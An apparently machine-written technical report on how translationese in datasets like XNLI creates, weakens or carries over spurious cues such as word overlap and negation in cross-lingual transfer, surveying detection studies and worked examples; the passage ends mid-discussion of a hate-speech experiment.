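# Translationese as a Source of Spurious Cues in Cross-Lingual Transfer

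## Where does translated text enter cross-lingual transfer?

Cross-lingual transfer uses task data in one language, usually English, to build a system that performs the same task in other languages. Much of it relies on translation. Developers machine-translate English training data into the target language, or machine-translate incoming text into English, and makers of test sets often hire translators to turn English test items into a dozen other languages. Translated text differs from text written directly in the same language in systematic ways, known as translationese. Because of these differences, a model may score higher or lower on a test for reasons that have little to do with how well it handles Spanish or Swahili.

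English is the usual starting point because labelled data is expensive. Someone has to write or check the right answer for every example, and a large training set needs hundreds of thousands of examples. In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) judged it nearly impossible to annotate data in every language a widely used product might have to handle. The imbalance between languages has lasted. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of 13,462 dataset records from language-processing research, lists English in 70.7% of the records that name no country and in 49.9% of those that do. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately excluded English benchmarks from its collection, yet English was still the most frequent language.

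### One task and its English data

Much of the research on translation and transfer uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Agić and Schluter (2017), in *Baselines and Test Data for Cross-Lingual Inference*, give an example from SNLI, a Stanford corpus of NLI pairs whose premises are photo captions. The premise "Female gymnasts warm up before a competition" entails "Gymnasts get ready for a competition," contradicts "Football players practice," and is neutral toward "Gymnasts get ready for the biggest competition of their life."

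Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI, a somewhat smaller but more varied successor to SNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of existing English text, including telephone transcripts, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus has 392,702 training pairs and another 40,000 for development and testing. Four more workers each chose a label for each of those 40,000 pairs, and the majority decided. Both halves of every pair are original English, but the premises come from existing text, while 387 workers wrote the hypotheses on request, repeatedly following the same few instructions.

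XNLI extends this material to other languages, though only for development and testing. Conneau and colleagues drew 250 new premises from each of ten sources and had the MultiNLI workers write three hypotheses for each, which gave 7,500 English pairs. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 languages, including French, German, Thai, Swahili and Urdu. The team copied the English labels to the translations and did not routinely relabel them.

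Two decisions in that procedure matter for the rest of this report. First, the team used translation instead of having speakers of each language write their own hypotheses. This kept the content the same in all 15 languages, so scores in Bulgarian and Hindi are based on the same items. Second, the team had the premises and hypotheses translated separately to keep translators from adding context that the English hypothesis lacked. As a result, the same English word can be translated differently in a premise and its hypothesis.

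Conneau and colleagues checked whether the labels survived translation. Two bilingual annotators each relabelled 100 English and 100 French examples, without seeing the English originals of the French ones, and recovered the agreed label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. The team also found a Chinese example whose label had flipped because the translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright" when the premise described someone standing, but such cases seemed rare. These checks concerned meaning, and a pair's wording can change a good deal even when its meaning is preserved.

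### The three transfer methods

The Spanish part of XNLI pairs the premise "Y se estremeció con el recuerdo" (roughly, someone shuddered at the memory) with the hypothesis "El pensamiento sobre el acontecimiento hizo su estremecimiento" (the thought of the event made them shudder), and labels the pair as entailment. A translator produced both sentences from English, and the stiff wording of the second shows it. Three standard methods let a system label this pair without human-written Spanish NLI data.

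In zero-shot transfer, developers take a multilingual model already trained on plain text in many languages and train it on the English MultiNLI pairs. They then test it on the Spanish pair without translating it. The model has not been trained on any Spanish NLI examples, so developers hope that what it learned in English carries over. In an early example, *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) applied one classifier, tuned only on English pairs, to every language in XNLI.

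In translate-train, a machine translation system translates the MultiNLI training pairs into Spanish. Developers train the model on that output, then test it on the same Spanish pair, again without translating it. Each new target language needs another translated training set and, in the original version of the method, another classifier.

In translate-test, developers train an English model on the untranslated English pairs. At test time, a machine translation system translates each Spanish pair into English before the model labels it. In XNLI, human translators produced the Spanish pairs from English, so the machine is translating them back.

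### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a surface feature that predicts the label in some body of data but isn't what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this by separating out the subset of input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong it is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Ordinary training does little to prevent them because it rewards correct labels regardless of how the model arrives at them.

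Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. The word *not* matters to whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise, but only when the two are read together. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever *not* appears in the hypothesis relies on a spurious cue.

English NLI data contains several spurious cues, which researchers documented in 2018 and 2019. The simplest test is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that never receives the premise. If labels depended on the relation between the two sentences, it could do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier this way. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, where guessing the most common label yields 34.3%, and 53.9% on the part of MultiNLI that resembles the training data, against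 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version on ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On MultiNLI it scored 55.5% against 35.5%. World knowledge might explain a little of that margin, since some hypotheses are implausible on their own, but the words that predict the label look much more like the habits of people writing quickly.

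Negation is the best known of them. When asked for a sentence that was definitely incorrect, many workers negated something. Given "Met my first girlfriend that way," one worker wrote "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the MultiNLI development pairs containing negation were contradictions, whereas an even split would give a third. In the training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used, only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs are entailments containing *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*.

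Hypothesis length is another cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. Workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by removing detail from the premise and neutral ones by adding it. In the gymnast example, the entailed hypothesis drops "female" and has six words, while the neutral one adds a superlative and has ten. The length cue is weaker in MultiNLI.

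The cue that matters most for translation is lexical overlap, the share of one text's words that also occur in the text it is paired with. In one MultiNLI premise, the Boston Center controller receives a third transmission from American 11, and the entailed hypothesis says that the controller "got" it. Ten of the hypothesis's eleven words are in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether models had learned to treat overlap as sufficient for entailment. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge," although both premises contain all of its words. In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule "full overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have negation in the premise but not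 in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

They then built a test set called HANS from sentence templates, with half of its items chosen so that overlap rules give the wrong answer. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect where the rules work, but where the rules fail, their accuracy was under 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, got 0% when the subject and object were swapped. A high hypothesis-only score shows that the data contains cues. The HANS results are stronger evidence because they are what one would expect from models that use such cues. The models' design may have contributed to the failure along with the data, but adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced it.

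These findings come from older models and do not describe today's large language models, but the datasets have not changed. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model with ordinary training scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where overlap is misleading. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists *not*, *nobody*, *no* and *never* as the top contradiction cues for a hypothesis-only model. Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not help much. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to three language models and found that BERT-based hypothesis-only classifiers could label the results with 86% to 96% accuracy. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

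Some of these cues survive translation. Conneau and colleagues found that in every XNLI language, a counterpart of *no*, *not* or *never* was among the two best single-word predictors of contradiction. Word overlap is more easily lost, because it depends on the same word appearing twice.

### Which text goes where

We can tell what kind of text each method uses from how XNLI was made. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) pointed out the resulting mismatch in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*.

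| Method | Text in training | Text at test on XNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | Original English | Human translation into the target language |
| Translate-train | Machine translation into the target language | Human translation into the target language |
| Translate-test | Original English | Machine translation into English of a human translation |

All three methods train on one type of text and test on another, whereas the English model they are compared with is trained and tested on original English. The cross-lingual transfer gap, the difference between a method's score in English and its score in another language, therefore compares a case where the training and test text match in type with one where they don't.

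Like XNLI, many multilingual test sets are translated from English. Of 242 multilingual evaluation datasets in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 85 are translations from English and 128 are original work. For a test set that Spanish speakers wrote themselves, the zero-shot row would read "original" in both columns, but the columns would still differ in the other two rows.

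In the first XNLI results, the better of two sentence encoders scored 73.7% on the English test items and 70.7% on the Spanish versions under translate-test, which machine-translates them into English. The classifier and the underlying items were the same, and the classifier received only English, so the three-point drop must come from what translation did to the text. Conneau and colleagues suggested translation errors, changes of style, or artifacts of the machine translation system as causes, but did not try to separate them.

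Zero-shot transfer is harder to interpret because the language and the type of text change together. The performance gap may reflect trouble with the language, the move from original to translated text, or both. Translate-train also changes both, since it replaces the original training data with translations into the test language, so either change could explain a gain.

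## How does translated text differ from original text?

The translation scholar Martin Gellerstam introduced the word *translationese* in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. He later wrote that translationese is not generally a sign of poor translation, as *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) notes. A translation can be accurate and pleasant to read and still use some words and constructions more or less often than text originally written in that language.

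In 1993 Mona Baker proposed looking for differences between translated and original text in corpora, large collections of text that a computer can search and count. She was interested in the effects of translation itself, which should appear whatever the source language. Gideon Toury emphasized features of the source text that carry over into the translation. Testing either idea requires translations and original texts in the same language on comparable subjects. Many researchers use Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament debates, where delegates speak their own languages and translators translate the speeches into the others. Parliamentary speech is a narrow genre, so results from it may not hold for news or fiction.

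### Four tendencies

Researchers usually sort the features of translationese into simplification, explicitation, normalisation and interference.

Simplification means that translations use plainer and less varied language. For example, characters who stroll, amble and trudge in the original novel might all walk in the translation. The usual measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) tested how well a classifier could separate translations from originals in English using one such feature at a time. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) quotes their results as 72% accuracy for the type-token ratio, 66% for mean word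 length and 65% for mean sentence length. Guessing would be right about half the time.

Explicitation means spelling out what the source leaves implied. A speaker says "It rained. We stayed home," and the translator writes "It rained, and we therefore stayed home." One can measure this by counting connectives. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, found *therefore* almost twice as often in translated Europarl English as in original English, and *furthermore* four times as often. However, *indeed* and *actually* were rarer in translations. Pronouns were also rarer, *he* by more than half, perhaps because translators write "the man" where the source has a pronoun. Koppel and Ordan point out that simplification could explain this equally well. In Volansky and colleagues' tests, classifiers using pronouns distinguished translations from originals with 77% accuracy.

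Normalisation is the tendency of translations to follow the conventions of the target language. A delegate might say "The budget, well, where is it?" and be translated as "Where is the budget?" The German simple past is a likely case. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) found that simple-past verbs such as *besuchte* ("visited") strongly pushed a classifier towards labelling text as translated. This fits an earlier analysis, which suggested that translators of parliamentary speeches preferred a more written style.

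Interference, the effect Toury described, occurs when features of the source language carry over into the translation. In an example from *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a machine translated the German phrase "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" as "gain more quality of life," where an English writer would more likely put "improve the quality of life." Word order can also carry over. To measure this, researchers replace each word with its part of speech (noun, verb, determiner and so on) and count the resulting sequences. In Volansky and colleagues' tests, single parts of speech distinguished translated from original text with 90% accuracy, pairs with 97% and triples with 98%. The frequencies of individual function words, grammatical words such as *of* and *the*, gave 96%, and three-word sequences with at least two function words gave 100%.

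These figures may overstate how much stronger interference is than simplification. A type-token ratio gives the classifier one number per text, whereas part-of-speech triples give it many to combine, and some of those may also reflect simplification or explicitation.

### Traces of the source language

Koppel and Ordan tested Baker's idea against Toury's. They took Europarl speeches translated into English from Italian, French, Spanish, German and Finnish, added speeches originally given in English, and split all the text into chunks of about 2,000 words. For each chunk they recorded only how often each of 300 function words occurred. Function words carry little information about a speech's subject, so a classifier restricted to them can't succeed just by detecting that a debate is about Finland.

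This classifier identified the correct source language for 92.7% of the translated chunks, compared with 20% for random guessing. It confused Italian, French and Spanish with one another fairly often, but rarely confused Finnish with any other language. Translations from French used *of* more often and *here* less often than the other translations, while those from German did the reverse.

Koppel and Ordan trained classifiers to separate translated from original English using translations from one source language, then tested them on translations from another. If translationese were the same for every source language, accuracy would not drop. Accuracy was between 95% and 98.3% when the training and test translations came from the same language, and 84.5% to 91.5% when they came from two different Romance languages. When one of the two languages was Finnish, it mostly fell to around 60%. For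 example, the word *me* was five times rarer in translations from Finnish than in original English, so a classifier trained on them learns to treat *me* as a mark of original text. This misleads it on translations from German, where *me* was a mark of translation.

Translations from different languages still share some features. The classifier separated translated from original English with 96.7% accuracy when trained on all five source languages together. When Koppel and Ordan kept only the twenty function words that best marked translated or original text across languages, accuracy rose above 80% even for the difficult Finnish pairings. They also tested newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. A classifier trained on Europarl was only 64.8% accurate on these articles, and one trained on the articles was 58.8% accurate on Europarl. Training on both raised accuracy to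 90.5%. So Baker and Toury were both right, but a detector needs training examples similar to the text it will be applied to.

### Machine translation and post-editing

Machine translation differs from human translation in kind, not just in quality. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* cites a 2020 comparison in which human translations of speech and of writing resembled each other, while machine translations followed fundamentally different patterns. The best-documented difference is that machine translations are less varied.

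In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three kinds of machine translation system on Europarl: an older phrase-based statistical system, an early neural design called an LSTM, and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each system then translated the source side of its own training data, and the team compared the output with the human text on the target side. These were the easiest conditions for the systems, since they had seen every sentence in training. The results for English into French were as follows.

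| Measure (French) | Human text | Phrase-based | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (× 1,000) | 3.02 | 1.79 | 1.56 | 2.07 |
| MTLD, variety within running text | 119.40 | 112.00 | 104.89 | 115.66 |
| Share of text outside the 2,000 commonest words | 13.61% | 11.74% | 10.88% | 11.75% |
| Occurrences of *présidente* (female president) | 1,490 | 496 | 291 | 617 |

The loss looks larger on some measures than on others. The Transformer's type-token ratio is 31% below that of the human text, but its MTLD is only 3% lower. MTLD is the average length of a stretch of text that keeps its type-token ratio above a set threshold, so it reflects variety from one sentence to the next. The type-token ratio here covers more than a million sentences and falls whenever a rare word disappears. Together, the two measures suggest that the Transformer's French reads about as varied as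 the human French, but that many uncommon words and word forms appear less often or not at all. All nine of the team's measures showed a loss, for both French and Spanish and for translation into English.

This probably happens because a system favours whichever translation was most frequent in its training data. A bilingual dictionary gave nine Spanish options for the English *look*. In the Transformer's output, *mirar* appeared 4,002 times, *vistazo* 182 times, and *ojeada* and *mirada* not at all. The human text in Europarl includes translations, so these losses come on top of whatever variety human translators had already removed.

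Many professional translators now post-edit, which means they correct machine output instead of starting from the source text. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited text with raw machine translation and with human translation from scratch in five language directions. Post-edited text had a type-token ratio 1.2% to 4.8% below that of human translation, and raw machine output was 2.9% to 10.9% below. The cleanest comparison is on Chinese news translated into English, where professionals produced both the post-edited and the from-scratch versions from the original source. The ratio for post-edited text was 4.8% lower in that comparison.

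To measure interference, Toral trained one language model on part-of-speech sequences from the source language and another on sequences from the target language. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a low perplexity means that the text follows patterns the model has learned. The score was:

difference = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model

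A low score means the translation's grammar resembles the source language more and the target language less. Human translation scored highest in every direction. Post-edited text scored 2% to 14% lower and machine translation 3% to 34% lower, although the two scored almost the same on the Chinese news. Neural systems showed less interference than statistical ones but also less lexical variety, so a system can improve on one feature of translationese while getting worse on another.

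Two of Toral's three datasets have flaws. In one, volunteers may have produced the human translations while professionals did the post-editing. In the other, the human translators worked from Czech, not from the language given to the machines. A 2017 study that Toral cites also found that neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell post-edited news from news translated from scratch. Even so, if the translators of a test set worked from machine drafts, their "human" translations will carry some traces of the machine output.

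### Translation by large language models

Large language models often produce unnatural translations, although learning from enormous amounts of untranslated text ought to make their translations more natural. Li and colleagues asked three expert translators to mark every unnatural stretch in translations by five models, 1,800 documents from English into Chinese and 900 from German into English. They counted a document as seriously affected if the marked stretches made up more than a fifth of it. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones were seriously affected. For Chinese, the share ranged from 36.0% for ALMA-13B, a model specialised in translation, to 76.0% for Mistral-7B, a small general chat model. Awkward sentence structure was more common than awkward phrases.

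Adding a request for natural style to the prompt did not reliably help, and in one setting it raised GPT-4's share of translations seriously affected by translationese from 50% to 53%. But when GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share fell from 43% to 25%, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate. Li and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the translation examples developers use to fine-tune such models (train them further for a particular task). They had the experts mark 500 of these examples, and 40.4% of the English–Chinese and 34.2% of the German–English ones were seriously affected by the same standard. Cleaning up the examples made the resulting translations more natural, which supports their explanation.

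These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the experts did not mark human translations of the same documents for comparison. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) covers 54 languages and compares human translations with machine translations. Both conventional neural systems and LLMs translated more literally than human translators, but recent LLMs had narrowed the gap considerably. When LLMs revised their own output several times, each version was less literal than the last, much as in the GPT-4 result.

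Besides literalness, translationese includes a loss of lexical variety, which seems to persist. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) examined web text in 24 languages that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had translated into English. A 100-megabyte sample of native English web text had a type-token ratio of 4.77%, while translated samples of the same size ranged from 1.98% for text from Kinyarwanda to 3.58% for text from Javanese. Because the samples contain different documents, some of that gap may reflect differences in what people write about in each language rather than the effects of translation.

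Kunz also trained a small language model on each translated sample. Models trained on translations from grammatically similar languages predicted each other's training text better, as one would expect if Koppel and Ordan's "dialects" also appear in LLM translations. Under translate-test, an English model therefore probably receives slightly different English when the source language is Swahili than when it is Spanish.

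### Automatic detection

The near-perfect accuracies from Volansky and colleagues are typical of long passages. Valentini and colleagues built their detectors from similar features, and also found some translationese in text that LLMs wrote without being asked to translate. The best evidence for short texts comes from Kunilovskaya's *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026), which covers European Parliament speeches in English and German, both translated in writing and interpreted live.

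| Study | Text to classify | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentini and colleagues | German, Spanish, Greek and English, about 2,000 tokens | Grammar, function words, simple ratios | 99.4% to 99.95% accuracy |
| Koppel and Ordan | English, about 2,000 words | Function words only | 96.7% accuracy |
| Valentini and colleagues | Pashto, ten sentences | Grammar, function words, simple ratios | 87.5% accuracy |
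| Kunilovskaya | English and German, whole speeches | Grammatical structure | F1 of 74 to 84 |
| Kunilovskaya | English and German, segments of 20 to 28 words on average | Grammatical structure | F1 of 56 to 61 |

F1 combines two kinds of error into one score, and random guessing would give about 50 here. The studies differ in features and amount of training data as well as text length, but Kunilovskaya's two rows use the same speeches and pool of features, and the score is still around 20 points lower for the shorter texts. Each sentence carries only a faint signal, which builds up over a page. Premise-hypothesis pairs in XNLI, the translated inference test set, are about as short as Kunilovskaya's segments. Grammar alone would rarely show that one such pair is a translation, but a small, consistent shift over thousands of pairs can still change a model's score.

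People find the task hard too. Kunz notes that classifiers have outperformed professional translators at it.

### What neural detectors pick up

Kunilovskaya also tried neural classifiers, which learn their own features from the words, on whole speeches. They scored above 96%, compared with 74 to 84% for classifiers using grammatical structure. Borah and colleagues give reason to doubt that the neural classifiers do better only because they find subtler traces of translation.

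Borah and colleagues studied 42,000 German paragraphs from Europarl, averaging 80 tokens each. Half were originally written in German and half were translated from Spanish. BERT, a pretrained language model, separated the two halves with 92% accuracy. Earlier work had shown that such classifiers rely partly on place names, treating Spanish places as signs of a translation and German places as signs of an original, because delegates from Spain tend to talk about Spain. Topic is a spurious cue because it has nothing to do with how translators write. Borah and colleagues call this reliance on topic "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

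To estimate how much topic could give away, they had topic-modelling software sort the paragraphs into groups by vocabulary, without telling it which were translations. They then supposed that someone guesses the majority class for every paragraph in a group. If a group holds 75 originals and 25 translations, calling all of them original is right 75% of the time. Averaged over all groups and weighted by size, this gives a measure known as purity:

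purity = (1/M) × Σ max(originals in group, translations in group)

M is the total number of paragraphs, and the sum runs over all the groups. With equal numbers of originals and translations, a purity of 0.5 means topic does not help predict the label, and 1 means topic predicts it perfectly. Borah and colleagues tried between 2 and 500 groups and obtained values from 0.55 to 0.62. They call the highest value the "topic floor" and recommend crediting a detector with detecting translation on this data only if its accuracy exceeds 62%, rather than 50%.

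The floor is a rough estimate. It could be too high, because purity tends to rise as groups get smaller, reaching 1 when each holds a single paragraph, and because some groups might reflect real translationese, such as a preference for certain verb forms. Small group size can't account for most of the result, since one of the two sorting methods scored best with only 10 to 30 groups. The floor could also be too low, because BERT could pick up finer differences in topic than the groups capture. Borah and colleagues call 0.62 an upper bound on what topic can predict, but it is safer to read it as a bound for the groupings they tried.

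They also removed topic information directly. When they replaced names of people, places and organisations with generic labels, accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. This drop probably understates the role of names, because the software detected only 42% of the names in a hand-checked sample, and *Alpen* ("Alps") was still among the strongest signs that a text was an original. In a stricter test, they replaced every word with its part of speech, which removes nearly all topic information and much real translationese. A version of BERT trained on these part-of-speech sequences still reached 78% accuracy.

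Translated text is therefore detectable from grammar alone, even in a paragraph of 80 tokens. But the results are a reason not to treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of how strong translationese is, because an unknown part of the 14-point gap between 78% and 92% comes from topic. A detector that depends on Spanish place names would fail on translated text about anything else. Claims about detectability are more convincing when the features exclude content words, as in Koppel and Ordan's tests, or when the detector also works on a different corpus. Koppel and Ordan's detector did much worse when tested on a different corpus.

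### Translation difficulty as an explanation

Kunilovskaya tests whether human translators produce translationese as a reasonable response to a hard task. On this account, a translator working on a difficult passage puts effort into keeping the content right and has less to spare for making it sound natural. Harder passages should then contain more translationese.

To measure the translationese in a segment, Kunilovskaya uses a "translatedness score," the probability that the grammar-based classifier assigns to the segment's being a translation. Difficulty has two parts. One is the effort of understanding the source, which the study estimates from features such as the depth of its sentence structure and how unpredictable its words are. The other is the effort of getting from one language to the other. An important measure of that is the entropy of translation options:

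H(T|S) = −Σ P(t|S) log₂ P(t|S)

P(t|S) is the share of cases where translators rendered the source word S as t. A word's entropy is zero if translators always render it the same way and one bit if it has two equally common renderings. More options raise the entropy further and give the translator more to decide.

Difficulty predicted translatedness, but weakly. The models explained between 6% and 21% of the variation in the score, with the best fit for written translation from English into German. For German into English, the best models explained 10% in both written translation and interpreting. Entropy and the complexity of the source sentence were the strongest predictors.

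Part of the weakness must come from the score itself. The segment-level classifier has an F1 of only 56 for written English, and much of the variation in its probabilities is probably noise that no account of difficulty could predict. A bigger problem for the theory is that deeper source sentences went with more translationese in written translation, as expected, but with less in live interpreting. Kunilovskaya suggests that interpreters under time pressure can't reproduce a complicated structure, so they rephrase it in forms more natural to the target language. That is plausible, but it means that greater difficulty can either increase or reduce translationese, depending on how much time the translator has.

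## When does a trace of translation become a spurious cue?

A trace of translation becomes a spurious cue when it is correlated with the label in the training data, and it harms performance when that correlation is different in the test data. Many traces have no such correlation. Suppose translated hypotheses contain *therefore* twice as often as original ones, but equally often in entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs. The word then carries no information about the label, so a model would not predict better by relying on it. An unfamiliar style may still lower accuracy somewhat without any spurious cue, because models handle unusual sentences less well.

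Let *a* be a cue, such as "at least 70% of the hypothesis's words are in the premise," and let *y* be a label, such as entailment. A model can profit from the cue if, in the training data,

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

In this example, that means entailment is more or less common among high-overlap pairs than among pairs in general. *UNMASK* uses this inequality to define a spurious correlation, and adds that a trained model may exploit only some of the cues that satisfy it. A cue that the model does exploit will mislead it if

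P(y | a) in training ≠ P(y | a) at test

The same condition applies to pairs without the cue, since a model also uses low overlap to predict labels. The comparison assumes that each label is equally common in both sets. Otherwise P(y | a) could change even if the text were unaltered.

These inequalities don't separate good evidence from bad. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) discusses the review "the pizza was amazing." If the reviewers like pizza, both *pizza* and *amazing* predict a positive label. Replacing *pizza* with *movie* usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing *amazing* with *greasy* reverses it. Eisenstein argues that correlations like the one with *pizza* are more likely to fail on new data, because word frequencies vary between collections while word meanings are fairly stable. Accurate translation changes frequencies but keeps meanings, so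 these are the correlations we would expect it to disturb.

### Translation weakens a cue

The premise "The children were playing in the park when it started to rain" contains all six words of the hypothesis "Children were playing in the park." One translator might translate the premise into Spanish as "Los niños estaban jugando en el parque cuando empezó a llover," and another, who has not seen the premise, might translate the hypothesis as "Los chicos jugaban en el parque." Both translations are good, but only four of the hypothesis's six words (*los*, *en*, *el* and *parque*) now appear in the premise. If a machine translated the hypothesis back into English as "The kids played in the park," four of its six words would again be in the original premise. In both cases the entailment still holds, but overlap has fallen from 100% to 67%.

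To see how such changes affect a score, suppose a test has two equally common classes, entailment and everything else, and a model's only rule is to predict entailment when overlap is at least 70%.

| | Original text | After separate translation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments on which the rule fires | 80% | 50% |
| Other pairs on which the rule fires | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy | (80 + 70) / 2 = 75% | (50 + 85) / 2 = 67.5% |
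| Pairs the model labels as entailment | (80 + 30) / 2 = 55% | (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5% |
| Share of entailments among high-overlap pairs | 73% | 77% |
| Share of entailments among low-overlap pairs | 22% | 37% |

The model gets better at recognising non-entailments and much worse at recognising entailments. This is because, as the last two rows show, high overlap is at least as good a sign of entailment as before, but low overlap is now a poorer sign of non-entailment. The model still treats every low-overlap pair as a non-entailment, and it is now wrong about 37% of them. Artetxe and colleagues also found that, on XNLI, models trained on original English predicted entailment too rarely on translated pairs.

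Training on translated data can correct the rule without improving the model's understanding. Suppose translation lowers every pair's overlap by exactly 15 percentage points. A model trained on translated pairs would then learn a cutoff of 55% instead of 70%, so its rule would fire on the same pairs as before and accuracy would return to 75%. But that cutoff would be too low for original text. If the rule fired on 90% of original entailments and 50% of other pairs, accuracy would be 70%, and the model would label 70% of all pairs as entailments.

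Real translation is less regular. The pair about the park lost 33 points, while another pair might lose none. Some entailments therefore drop below pairs they used to outrank, and no single cutoff can restore the order. If the best cutoff classified 74% of translated entailments and 34% of other pairs as entailments, accuracy would recover only to 70%.

### Translation carries a cue over

Other cues pass through translation almost unchanged, because translation normally keeps a negated sentence negated and a short one short. For *XNLIeu*, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) machine-translated XNLI into Basque and had professionals correct the output. They also built a native test set of 621 pairs, with premises from Basque news and hypotheses written by Basque speakers. The table gives the average hypothesis length in tokens and the frequency of *ez*, the Basque word for "no" or "not."

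| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, English XNLI | 9.89 | 11.40 | 10.39 |
| Length, Basque translation | 8.15 | 9.31 | 8.73 |
| Length, native Basque | 8.95 | 9.41 | 9.94 |
| *ez*, Basque translation | 0.58% | 0.33% | 1.61% |
| *ez*, native Basque | not in the top five words | 0.37% | 0.45% |

The Basque translations are shorter than the English, but the three labels rank in the same order by length. *Ez* is almost three times as frequent in contradictions as in entailments, and nearly five times as frequent as in neutral pairs. Even word overlap partly survives, since entailed hypotheses still share the most words with their premises.

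In the native set, *ez* hardly distinguishes contradictions from neutral pairs. Native writing alone doesn't explain this, because the guidelines asked the writers to avoid using negation to create contradictions. Without that instruction, Basque writers might well have relied on negation as the American crowdworkers did.

A cue that survives translation has roughly the same P(y | a) in training and at test, so it raises the test score. Hypothesis-only models give some idea of how much information remains. On *AmericasNLI* (2021), a translated NLI test set in Indigenous languages of the Americas, the best hypothesis-only model, trained on machine-translated data, reached 44.23%, compared with 33% for guessing. Nearly all the zero-shot and translate-train models did better when they also received the premise, so they were not relying on the hypotheses alone. The harm from a surviving cue appears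 only when the test data lacks that cue, as the native Basque set largely does for negation.

### Translation creates a cue

Translation can also introduce a cue that the original data did not contain. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives an example from image recognition, a collection of bird photographs in which only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. The signature predicts the label only because of how the collection was assembled. Traces of translation can predict the label in the same way when a dataset mixes translated and original items and the translated ones mostly belong to one class.

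*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the clearest documented case, a classifier from Astroware AI that screens requests to a language model for harmful intent. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful training examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt, along with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, into all the languages they added. Non-Latin script then appeared in both classes and no longer predicted the label.

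Script is much easier to detect than translationese, so this case doesn't show that a classifier would pick up subtler traces. The developers did worry about one subtler trace, which is that language models tend to turn slangy or terse requests into clean, formal prose. A classifier could use that polish to predict the label, so the developers had the translating model name the tone of each source text before translating it, then keep that tone in the translation.

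*Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that came closer to testing translationese itself, though it was not designed to. The researchers machine-translated hateful English posts to get more hateful examples in Hindi and Vietnamese. Each training set held 450 original non-hateful posts, 100 original hateful posts and between 50 and 350 translated hateful posts. Every translated post in training was therefore hateful (P(hateful | translated) = 1), while the test data contained no translations.

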